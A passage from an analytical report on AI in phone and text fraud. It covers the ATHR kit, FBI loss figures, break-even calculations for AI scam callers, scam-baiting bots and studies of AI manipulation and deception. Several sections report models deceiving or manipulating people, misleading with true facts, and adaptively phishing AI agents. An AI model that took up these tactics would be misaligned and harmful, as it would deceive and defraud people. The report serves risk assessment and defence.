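How much the ATHR agent adapts is less clear. A model might compose every reply and use the script's 10 sections only as an agenda, as the week-long romance-baiting agent did with its daily plans. Or it might follow the script so closely that it couldn't handle an unexpected question. The word "agent" doesn't establish which is true, and Abnormal AI shows parts of the script but no transcript of a call.

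A screenshot of ATHR's dashboard shows 243 interactions and 12 active sessions. An interaction could be anything from a hang-up to a theft, and the kit also handles calls made by people. Other screenshots show captured email addresses and passwords, but they don't show whether an AI or a person was on the phone, and the data could be from tests. Abnormal AI sells email security, so it has a commercial reason to make the kit sound formidable.

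The price is weak evidence that ATHR works. A seller who takes 10% of the profits earns more when buyers succeed, but the $4,000 makes the sale worthwhile even if they fail. ATHR also includes a full workspace for human operators, which suggests its makers didn't expect every buyer to rely on the AI.

### What recorded calls reveal

A lot of telephone fraud is still scripted. In a collection of 10,211 recorded scam and spam calls from 2026, half used one of five openings, as one would expect if callers were replaying the same recordings.

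However, the opening of a call is a poor test of whether the rest adapts to what the other person says. An AI agent can greet everyone with the same sentence and then improvise its later replies, as a human telemarketer might. To detect AI callers, researchers would need to answer calls to decoy numbers, say something unexpected and listen to the response.

Most data about nuisance calls includes no conversation. *Robocalls* (2026) used more than 100,000 decoy phone numbers in several parts of the world and released over 8.7 million call records, but only 677 audio recordings and 839 transcripts. Call records can show when a campaign started or whom it targeted, but not whether a recording, a person or a language model was speaking.

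### What the FBI's AI figure counts

For 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. That was about 2% of the roughly one million complaints it received and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI adds the "AI related" label to ordinary categories of crime, so the $893 million is already included in the total.

News reports on the FBI's AI chapter give part of the breakdown. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the investment figure, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives those for romance scams and business email compromise (fraud that uses fake or hijacked business email).

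| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses with the AI label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | over $30 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4% |

None of these figures measures AI-held conversations specifically. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the FBI's chapter covers AI-written emails, fake profiles, cloned voices and faked video in job interviews. The total could include someone who lost money after seeing a faked video of a celebrity, even if a person wrote every later message. Scams involving a relative in distress, which get a lot of publicity, accounted for just over $5 million.

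The label also depends on what the victims noticed. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed. People who haven't recognised the fraud can hardly report that a chatbot wrote the messages. Victims can also mistake a human voice for AI, as many listeners did in the detection studies.

The interviews suggest that the label misses a lot of AI assistance. If the daily use of ChatGPT that insiders described is typical of the compounds, AI helped scammers take much of the $7.2 billion that the FBI attributes to cryptocurrency investment fraud, far more than the $632 million in the table. The same interviews suggest that very little of this money came from conversations that AI held alone, and we may learn almost nothing about AI autonomy from the FBI's $632 million figure.

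Victims of crimes with the AI label lost an average of about $40,000 each, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. The mix of crimes, rather than AI, could explain the difference. Investment fraud makes up about 70% of the labelled losses, and the average investment complaint involves $118,500 with or without AI.

Seized computers would be much better evidence than complaints. Records from the passcode service OTP Agency showed how many calls its customers had made, and similar records from an AI calling service could show which replies a model wrote and which calls led to a theft.

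### Does an AI caller make money?

Heiding and colleagues estimated that phone fraud would lose $27 an hour with a human caller on US wages. Three of the six AI voice models they compared would also lose money, while those from Google (Gemini), Sesame and ElevenLabs would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour.

Before making any calls, the fraudster has to build the system. The researchers allowed 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, which comes to $16,120. If $D$ is the development cost, $h$ is the hourly profit from one phone line and $k$ is the number of lines, then

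$$\text{days of nonstop calling to break even} = \frac{D}{24\,k\,h}$$

With one line, this takes 226 days for ElevenLabs, 282 for Gemini and 655 for Sesame. The implied hourly profits are about $2.97, $2.38 and $1.03. These figures assume calls around the clock, so a real fraudster would take longer on one line, because few people answer calls from their bank at night. At eight hours a day, ElevenLabs would take 678 days.

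But nobody would build an AI caller to run one line. Running 30 calls at once, CallFlow's default limit, would cut those 678 days to about 23, if the fraudster could find enough people to call and the phone companies didn't block the numbers. The development cost therefore matters much less than one would conclude from the 226 days. However, if each line loses money, adding more lines increases the loss.

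The hourly profit is more sensitive to the assumptions, because it is a small difference between two larger figures. In an invented example, an AI caller costs $10 an hour to run and brings in $13. It could earn that $13 by making 30 two-minute calls an hour, if one call in 1,000 succeeded and each success was worth about $430. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from one phone line and a development cost of $16,120.

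| Change | Total hourly profit | Days of nonstop calling to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | 224 |
| Success rate falls by a quarter | −$0.25 | Never |
| Success rate doubles | $16 | 42 |
| Running cost halves | $8 | 84 |
| Development costs $4,000 | $3 | 56 |
| 30 lines instead of one | $90 | 7 |

The running cost in this example is a little below that of ViKing's calls in 2024. Figueiredo and colleagues paid an average of 38.5 cents for each call that asked for a secret, or roughly $13 per hour of conversation. The synthetic voice accounted for 72% of that cost, so cheaper speech synthesis would help a fraudster more than a cheaper language model.

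Figueiredo and colleagues also calculated that each successful call would have to bring in more than $1.16 to make a profit if targets were as wary as their most heavily warned participants. That figure assumes that one in three calls succeeds, a rate measured among people guarding an invented company's secrets, so it may make phone fraud look easier to profit from than it is. If only one call in 1,000 succeeded, each success would have to bring in $385 to break even.

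Even $385 isn't much to spend on a successful fraud. Americans who complained to the FBI about government impersonators in 2025 lost an average of about $24,600. If a fraudster could keep that much from each success, ViKing's calls would break even if one in 64,000 succeeded. A real operation would do worse, because people with large losses may be more likely to complain, and the fraudster also has to pay to launder the money. Plausible assumptions can produce anything from a steady loss to an enormous profit. The result depends most on how often an AI caller gets real money out of real people, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

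Buying a kit would also change the calculation, because few fraudsters would then need to spend 260 hours on development. If ATHR's agents earned the same $2.97 an hour as the best caller in the study, the buyer would keep $2.67 after the seller's 10% and recover the $4,000 in 62 days on a single line running around the clock.

### Cheaper than whom?

The comparison with US wages is the least realistic part of the estimate, since a fraudster can hire callers almost anywhere. If callers differed only in pay, the fraudster would break even by paying $27 an hour less than the US wage. If that wage were $33, another invented number, the calls would bring in $6 an hour, and a caller paid $2 an hour would make the fraudster $4 an hour, more than any of the AI models would.

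Heiding, who led the study, also wrote in an online comment that hiring a worker in the Philippines at $2 an hour would still be more profitable than using the AI voices, though he expected this to change in the coming years. For phishing emails, he says, AI already costs less than scammers in lower-income countries. Emails need no synthetic speech or phone line, so scammers may automate written fraud well before they automate calls.

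Legitimate businesses have had some of the same trouble making voice AI profitable. *The Economics of Replacing Call Center Workers With AIs*, a post about the industry in 2025, describes a company that sells AI receptionists to Canadian walk-in clinics and charges barely more than its costs. A fraudster may accept more mistakes, since he doesn't have to book appointments accurately. But both have to pay for speech and telephone time, so a call isn't necessarily almost free just because no person is talking.

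Operations like Work Panel pay callers a fee for each success, so hourly wages are also the wrong cost to compare with AI. A failed call by a human costs the fraudster little, whereas an AI service charges for every minute. AI is cheaper only when its running costs per success are lower than the fee, which is harder when few calls succeed.

Insiders in the compounds described trafficked labour as cheaper than AI models. This is a little surprising, because a model can write text much more cheaply than it can hold a phone call, and a syndicate has to house, feed and guard its workers. But syndicates recover some of these costs by charging workers inflated prices, and one insider recalled a bill for "breathing seaside air". Each worker also handles dozens of conversations at once, which lowers the cost per conversation.

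Some insiders may have been wrong about the costs, since a low-level worker would rarely see the accounts. But others had technical or managerial jobs and probably knew more. Syndicates also have a reason to wait, because their current method already makes a great deal of money. Police pressure could change that. Gressel and colleagues point out that raids make a large workforce a liability, while software can run from anywhere.

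The choice between AI and a person also depends on whether the fraudster is short of callers or targets. A fraudster with millions of phone numbers and nobody to call them can profit from even a mediocre AI. When there are only 50 promising targets, a skilled person may extract enough extra money from each one to far exceed what the AI would save. This would explain why syndicates experiment with automating first contact but leave the final theft to specialists.

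NASCUS's *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (2026) reports a much larger estimate from Interpol, which calculated that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional fraud. That figure covers AI assistance in general, so most of the gain could come from better translations or fake documents. Criminals who adopt AI early may also have been more successful to begin with. The estimate supports the view that AI helps fraudsters, but it can't show that having AI hold the conversation increases profits.

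### Bots that waste fraudsters' time

Defenders can use cheap conversation too. Scam baiters already pretend to be victims to keep fraudsters busy and expose them. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) used YouTube transcripts of such calls to study the stages and scripts of phone scams. The researchers excluded baiters who mocked the scammers and kept those who played the victim seriously. They acknowledge that the calls don't represent encounters with real victims, but the scammers' side of the conversation is genuine.

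A chatbot can do the same job without getting bored. In 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a bot that talks to fraudsters in the voice of an elderly woman. Such bots could also give researchers far more recordings than a few YouTube channels can. They could ask unexpected questions that reveal whether a caller is a person, a recording or a model.

Bots that keep scam callers talking could greatly reduce a fraudster's profits. Suppose one in ten calls from the invented AI caller, which makes 30 two-minute calls an hour, now reaches a bot that keeps it talking for 20 minutes. The caller gets through to only about 14 real people an hour, so its hourly income falls from $13 to about $6. Since it still costs $10 an hour to run, it loses nearly $4 an hour. If the fraudster has it hang up after five minutes, it roughly breaks even, but it also abandons any real target who takes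 longer than that to persuade.

Bots protect people more directly when the fraudster is human. A human caller who spends twenty minutes with a bot could have phoned ten other people in that time, and the defender pays about $3.33 for the call at the same running cost. An AI caller can start another copy and phone those ten people anyway, so the bot costs the fraudster money but spares nobody a call until the losses make the fraudster stop.

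The bots also have to reach the fraudsters. This is relatively easy with schemes like ATHR, which send out a phone number and wait for people to call. It is harder with romance baiting, because workers look for targets who have money and seem receptive, and drop the rest. A bot would need a convincing backstory to avoid being dropped, and a worker with dozens of chats open would lose only a little time to it.

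Wasting the time of scam-compound workers can also harm them. Many are trafficking victims who face punishment if they miss their targets, so a bot that keeps one busy for a week may protect somebody's savings but may also get the worker beaten.

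## Which tests measure the risk?

No published test measures the whole risk. The closest put a real person in conversation with an AI that hides its purpose, but only something minor is at stake, such as an invented password or a free app. The cheapest tests replace the person with a second language model, which gives weak evidence of whether people would be deceived. The choice of test also matters outside research, because some AI companies and the EU now treat manipulation as a risk that developers should assess.

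### What each design can show

The simplest design is a single-prompt benchmark, in which researchers send a model a fixed set of prompts and score each reply. DarkBench, one of several that Akbulut and colleagues review, tests for manipulative habits such as flattering users or trying to keep them in the conversation. Such a benchmark can show whether a model will write a manipulative message, and it costs so little that a developer can rerun it on every new version. But nobody replies to the message, so the benchmark can't show how the model would respond to an objection.

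A test can cover a whole conversation by having a second model play the victim. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models try to scam other models. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how far one model misled another. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would warn a user about a scam in progress. Researchers can run thousands of these exchanges without endangering anyone, but the results depend on how the models behave when they play people.

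Other designs use human raters or targets. People who rate recordings, as in the phone survey by Heiding and colleagues, can judge how a caller comes across but not how it adapts during a conversation. Conversations with study volunteers, as in the ViKing experiment, test adaptation too. Field tests, such as the DEF CON calling contests, add targets who don't expect a test, but are harder to control.

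| Study | Live adaptation | Human target | Hidden purpose | Costly action | Voice | Duration | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | No | No | No | No | No | One reply | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Up to 10 turns | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | No | One short chat | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | Up to five stages | No |
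| Heiding and colleagues (phone survey) | No | Yes | Imagined | Imagined | Yes | One recording | Yes, recorded voices |
| Figueiredo and colleagues (ViKing) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, invented secrets | Yes | About two minutes | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slight, personal details | No | One chat | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small, part of a bonus | No | At least five turns | No, information cards |
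| Gressel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slight, installing an app | No | A week | Yes, briefly trained |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (charity contest) | Yes | Yes | No | Small, up to £1 | No | One chat | Yes, professional fundraisers |
| DEF CON match, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slight, an employer's details | Yes | 22 minutes a side | Yes, two professionals |

None of these studies combines a voice, a hidden purpose and an action that costs the target real money. The DEF CON match fills the most columns, but it was tiny, so it isn't necessarily the most informative. Only the romance-baiting trial lasted longer than one sitting.

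### When a model plays the victim

The scam simulation by Yuan and colleagues is the largest of its kind. Eight models alternated as scammer and victim in 18,648 text conversations, in English and Chinese, covering ten types of fraud described by China's Ministry of Public Security. Each conversation ran for at most 10 turns. The scammer model recorded how the conversation ended, and two people checked that record against the transcript.

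Between 4.1% and 5.4% of the scams succeeded, depending on the language. The victim recognised the scam in 33% to 38% of conversations, and another 30% to 41% ended without a clear result, usually close to the turn limit. The rest, more than a fifth, broke down, mostly because a model's safety rules stopped it from continuing. Excluding the conversations that broke down would raise the success rate to between 5% and 8%.

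The researchers say their rates don't estimate real-world effectiveness, so the results don't mean that AI scams fail 95% of the time. They asked the victim model to play an ordinary user in a potentially suspicious situation, a hint that real targets don't get. For safety, the scammer had to write labelled blanks in place of codes, links and sums of money, which would make most people suspicious. The ten-turn conversations were also far too short for romance baiting.

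The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT models because these refused every time at the first message. This was sensible for a study of how scams unfold, but the results cover only models that complied. A developer testing its model's safety would count those refusals as the main finding.

The transcripts are probably more useful than the success rate. English-language scammers created urgency more often than Chinese-language ones (78% against 51%), and in both languages more than 80% tried to move the conversation to another channel. Victim models tended to respond to urgency by delaying and to claims of authority by checking them independently. Both responses are reasonable for people to practise, whether or not they would think of them unprompted.

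### Measuring what the victim believes

Abdulhai and colleagues score a conversation by how far it moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. Suppose (this example is invented) that a house has no garage and a buyer starts out 50% sure that it has one. The seller says nothing false but talks about how easy it is to park, and the buyer ends up 90% sure. The buyer's error has grown from 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers' measure, *belief misalignment*, adds up these changes over every fact that matters and divides by $n$, the number of messages the seller sent:

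$$\text{belief misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i \left|b_i^{\text{after}} - f_i\right| - \sum_i \left|b_i^{\text{before}} - f_i\right|\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if fact $i$ is true and 0 if false, and $b_i$ is the buyer's confidence in it. If the seller sent four messages and no other belief changed, the score is 0.1. A negative score means the buyer ended up better informed.

Counting false statements would miss this seller. When 20 people rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations, their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the number of false statements (0.61). Belief misalignment should therefore be good at detecting the misleading use of true facts, which was effective in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

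But the listener was also a language model, with no reason to suspect the speaker, and a separate model estimated what it believed. The human raters were reading about somebody else's conversation, so their ratings show that the measure agrees with what looks deceptive to an observer, but not that they would have been deceived themselves.

The study's models, all from 2024 or earlier, made deceptive statements in about 26% of their turns without being told to deceive, as rated by a judge model. The effect of further training for usefulness and safety depended heavily on the task, which a single deception score for each model would hide. For one large Llama model, this training raised belief misalignment from 0.20 to 0.67 (on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1) when the model was selling a house, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 when the model was giving nutrition advice.

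The researchers also used the measure to train a small model, rewarding it for keeping belief misalignment low. It scored 0.11 on the house task, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary version, but was less successful at selling. A fraudster could presumably reverse the reward to train a model to mislead.

*OpenDeception* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also uses conversations between AI agents to assess deception. Akbulut and colleagues object to such benchmarks in general because manipulation takes two parties, and an attempt succeeds only if a human changes their view.

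### Testing the defender

Xu and colleagues instead tested whether an AI assistant would protect someone who is being scammed. They wrote 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them fraudulent, and showed each one to five models, one stage at a time. At every stage, each model could let the renter continue, suggest checking something, give a warning or stop the conversation.

In what the study calls "live" interaction, the defender saw the conversation unfold, but the scammer's messages were scripted in advance and did not respond to anything the defender did. A real scammer might have persuaded the renter to ignore a warning.

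| Model | Stepped in during a scam | Stepped in during a genuine rental |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 (small) | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 (small) | 0% | 0% |

None of the five models explicitly endorsed a harmful request, so a test that counted only bad advice would have given them all a perfect score, including the Qwen model that never warned anyone. The Llama model did even worse, since it intervened more often when the rental was genuine than when it was fraudulent.

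The models also gave the wrong reason for some of their warnings. Claude gave a warning in 51 of the 60 scams in which the supposed agent had no control over the property, but it correctly identified the problem in its first warning in only 16. A renter given the wrong reason might check the agent's identity, find that it is real, and pay. The study can't show how often that would happen, because no renters received the warnings.

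### Why a simulated victim can mislead

Researchers have started to compare model victims directly with people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to judge each reply while playing the original poster.

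The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. One GLM model mostly rejected replies that had worked on people, while a small Gemini model mostly accepted replies that hadn't. Some of the models' disagreement with people may come from the forum, because a person who didn't mark a reply may never have read it. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the humans, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

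They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A test that uses simulated victims with the same bias would probably underestimate the risk from romance baiting and fake calls from a relative in distress, which depend on emotion, and might overestimate the risk from callers who claim to be from a bank.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched each of 391 British participants with a model given that person's age, personality scores and other details. The participants read Reddit comments on three topics, including universal basic income, and said whether their views had changed. When also given the person's actual starting view, five of the six models showed no clear lean in either direction on average. Without it, all six failed, and the personal details made no consistent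 difference.

Even the better simulations got the pattern of change wrong. People usually kept their view, but when they changed it, they tended to change it a lot. The models' answers shifted more often but by less. This is a serious flaw in a test of fraud risk, because fraud depends on strongly influencing a few people, and a simulation could match the average change exactly and still miss them.

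A simulated victim can also be far too easy to influence. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), one persuader was a program that only repeated that the claim under discussion was true, or that it was false. On average, it moved ordinary model victims about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5 did with real arguments. In one case, both persuaders were supposed to argue against letting governments censor the internet. The victim began its conversation with GPT-5 at about 3% agreement with censorship and stayed there, but the repeating program moved the same victim to 92% agreement.

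The choice of victim also changed which persuader looked most dangerous. When Moore and colleagues ranked the repeating program against five leading models, it came second with an ordinary model as the victim, first with a model that had been given a map of related beliefs, and last with a victim that updated those beliefs by fixed mathematical rules. The human participants talked only to GPT-5, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to the repetition, but they seem very unlikely to find it more convincing than most leading models.

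The rule-based victim seems to be an improvement. A language model judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for how human-like they were, about the same as real conversations (80) and higher than the ordinary model victim's (65). But in a small test of reproducing particular people's responses, the rule-based victim was barely more accurate than the others.

None of these comparisons involved fraud, where the errors could be larger. A model has read many warnings about scams, which may make it more suspicious than a person, but it has no savings to protect or family to worry about, and it can't hang up and call the bank. Since the errors run in both directions, no simple correction would turn a simulated success rate into a human one.

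### When the victim really is an AI

Some tests use an AI agent as the victim, because an agent that can read its user's email and spend their money may be worth deceiving directly. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model posed as a relative, colleague or official and tried to talk such agents into sending money or giving up passwords in a simulated set of apps. The model adapted its approach when an agent refused. In the Chinese version of the tests, the attacks' success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against a small Qwen model.

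The agent is playing itself in these tests, so the results avoid the problem of a model pretending to be human. But they measure a different risk, because an agent's willingness to send money to an impostor doesn't show whether its owner would have sent it. A headline saying that AI scams succeed 84% of the time would mislead most readers.

One lesson that does carry over to tests on people is that fixed messages can make a target look safe simply because the attacker has no chance to learn. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, first gave six email agents phishing messages from old public collections, and all six caught every one. The researchers then had a model repeatedly rewrite its instructions for composing phishing emails, keeping the changes that worked best against a particular agent. Four of the six agents became much more vulnerable, while the Claude and Gemini agents remained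 fairly resistant. Human trials of phone and text deception have mostly used agents refined only in small pilots, if at all, so these trials may have the same weakness.

### Ten thousand people and a biased adviser

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough test of manipulation on real people. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in total, covering public policy, investment and health in the UK, the US and India.

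Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy, how they would split money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. They knew it was an AI but not that it had a goal of steering them towards one option.

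Half of the chat group got a model that was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. The other half got a model that was told to pursue the goal without inventing information or deceiving anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, first by making a commitment such as agreeing to sign a petition, and then by giving up or risking part of a small bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers explained this at the end.

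The paper reports most of its results as odds ratios, but its counts give the percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** existing view grew much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated from the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Investment:** existing preference grew much stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
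| Switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** existing preference grew much stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Spent the bonus on a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The study's largest odds ratio is 4.76, for strengthening an investment preference. In terms of probability, people were 2.9 times as likely to end up with a much stronger preference after talking to the manipulative model as after reading the cards. For investing the bonus, the odds ratio of 1.52 means they were only 1.2 times as likely to invest it.

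The model changed participants' actions much less than their opinions. It clearly increased petition signing and investment of the bonus, but the differences in donations, requests for advice and spending on supplements could all be due to chance. Investing the bonus wasn't obviously a bad decision, since participants believed the money might double, stay the same or halve. The experiment therefore shows that a model with a hidden goal can influence what people do with about £1, but it doesn't show that the model can get them to act against their own interests.

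In the health experiments, the model given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that its safety rules on medical subjects made its conversation duller. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. Any risk score from a test like this depends partly on the quality of the control material, so a developer could make its model look safer by writing more persuasive cards.

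The results also varied by country, and India differed from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the policy and health experiments, but their views strengthened less. A company would have missed this pattern if it had tested only Americans or measured only opinions.

### Why counting tactics isn't enough

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity by having a language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, attacks on an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and two ways of making people doubt themselves or the sources around them. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a goal but no such instructions.

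The instructed model used these tactics more than three times as often but persuaded hardly any more people. In the policy experiments, 40% of participants agreed to sign the petition after talking to it, compared with 39% for the model with only a goal, and none of the other policy outcomes differed clearly either.

One possible reason is that some of the tactics backfire. People who saw appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds in the model's direction, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about other sources were associated with more change. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting. Another possible reason is that both versions of the model could make plenty of ordinary arguments, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be the main source of AI persuasiveness in text. If arguments account for most of the persuasion,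 adding guilt to a third of the replies may not change much.

Propensity is also a poor stand-in for efficacy in fraud because the list of eight tactics doesn't include a false identity or a calm, plausible lie. The man in the parcel call uses none of the eight, so a test that counted them would give his call a score of zero, even though it is an obvious deception.

The count is also uncertain. The model that did the checking was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Experts who reviewed a few of the difficult cases barely agreed with the model, and they agreed even less with untrained people. Such mistakes would tend to hide a real link between tactics and outcomes.

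The evidence also doesn't show that manipulative tactics are ineffective. Outside the policy experiments, instructions to manipulate sometimes helped. The instructed model strengthened more investment preferences (49% against 42%) and got more people to switch supplements (55% against 41%). Nobody knows how often it used manipulative tactics in those conversations, because the researchers hadn't checked their counting method on subjects other than policy.

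Propensity is still worth measuring. A developer can check it before release without recruiting thousands of people, and a model that tries to frighten or shame its users is flawed even if they ignore the attempts. But developers should measure it in conversations with real people where possible. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the instructed model and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the other. They attribute this to real and simulated participants behaving differently. They could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would see its replies, which may explain some of the increase.

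### How far the DeepMind study applies to fraud

These experiments are better evidence about biased advice than about fraud. The model was openly an AI and never claimed to be a bank or a relative. It communicated only in text, and the study had no human persuaders for comparison. The researchers list voice, companionship, romance and vulnerable people as subjects for future work.

The conversations were also short. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that single-session tests miss changes that build up gradually, and that influence spread over many conversations is harder to detect. They describe controlled trials of AI companions that ran for three to 12 weeks, so researchers can study people for about as long as a romance scam takes. But those trials measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence, not whether people would do what the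 companion asked.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants in longer trials drop out, have to chat on a schedule, and may behave differently because they know they are being recorded. Paying people to keep talking would reduce drop-outs but hide how many targets lose interest, while letting people leave would require many more participants.

### What developers and regulators ask for

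In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which model abilities call for extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that somebody could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company used Akbulut and colleagues' method for the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

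It's unclear how an experiment of this kind could show that a model had reached the threshold. The researchers argue for a profile of results across subjects and countries instead of a single score. That makes sense scientifically, but a model either reaches a threshold or doesn't. Gemini 3 Pro had a large effect on investment preferences and little or none on health decisions. Someone has to decide which result counts, and how a change in what people do with £1 relates to severe harm.

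OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The April 2025 version leaves it to other measures, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures could catch a fraudster who uses OpenAI's own services, but they don't require the company to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

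In a 2024 persuasion experiment by Anthropic, people read one written argument by a model or a person and said whether their view had changed. The experiment included no conversation, so it couldn't have detected an ability to adapt during one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged persuasion as a risk but set no threshold, on the grounds that nobody understood the ability well enough yet.

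As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Ethical experiments can't cause such harm, so a regulator would have to rely on real cases or extrapolate from much smaller effects in a trial.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies earlier. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation mainly as influence over large populations or important decision-makers, which fits election campaigns better than many separate romance scams. A developer could plausibly meet this duty by testing text conversations about politics, without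 checking whether its voice model can persuade someone to read out a passcode.
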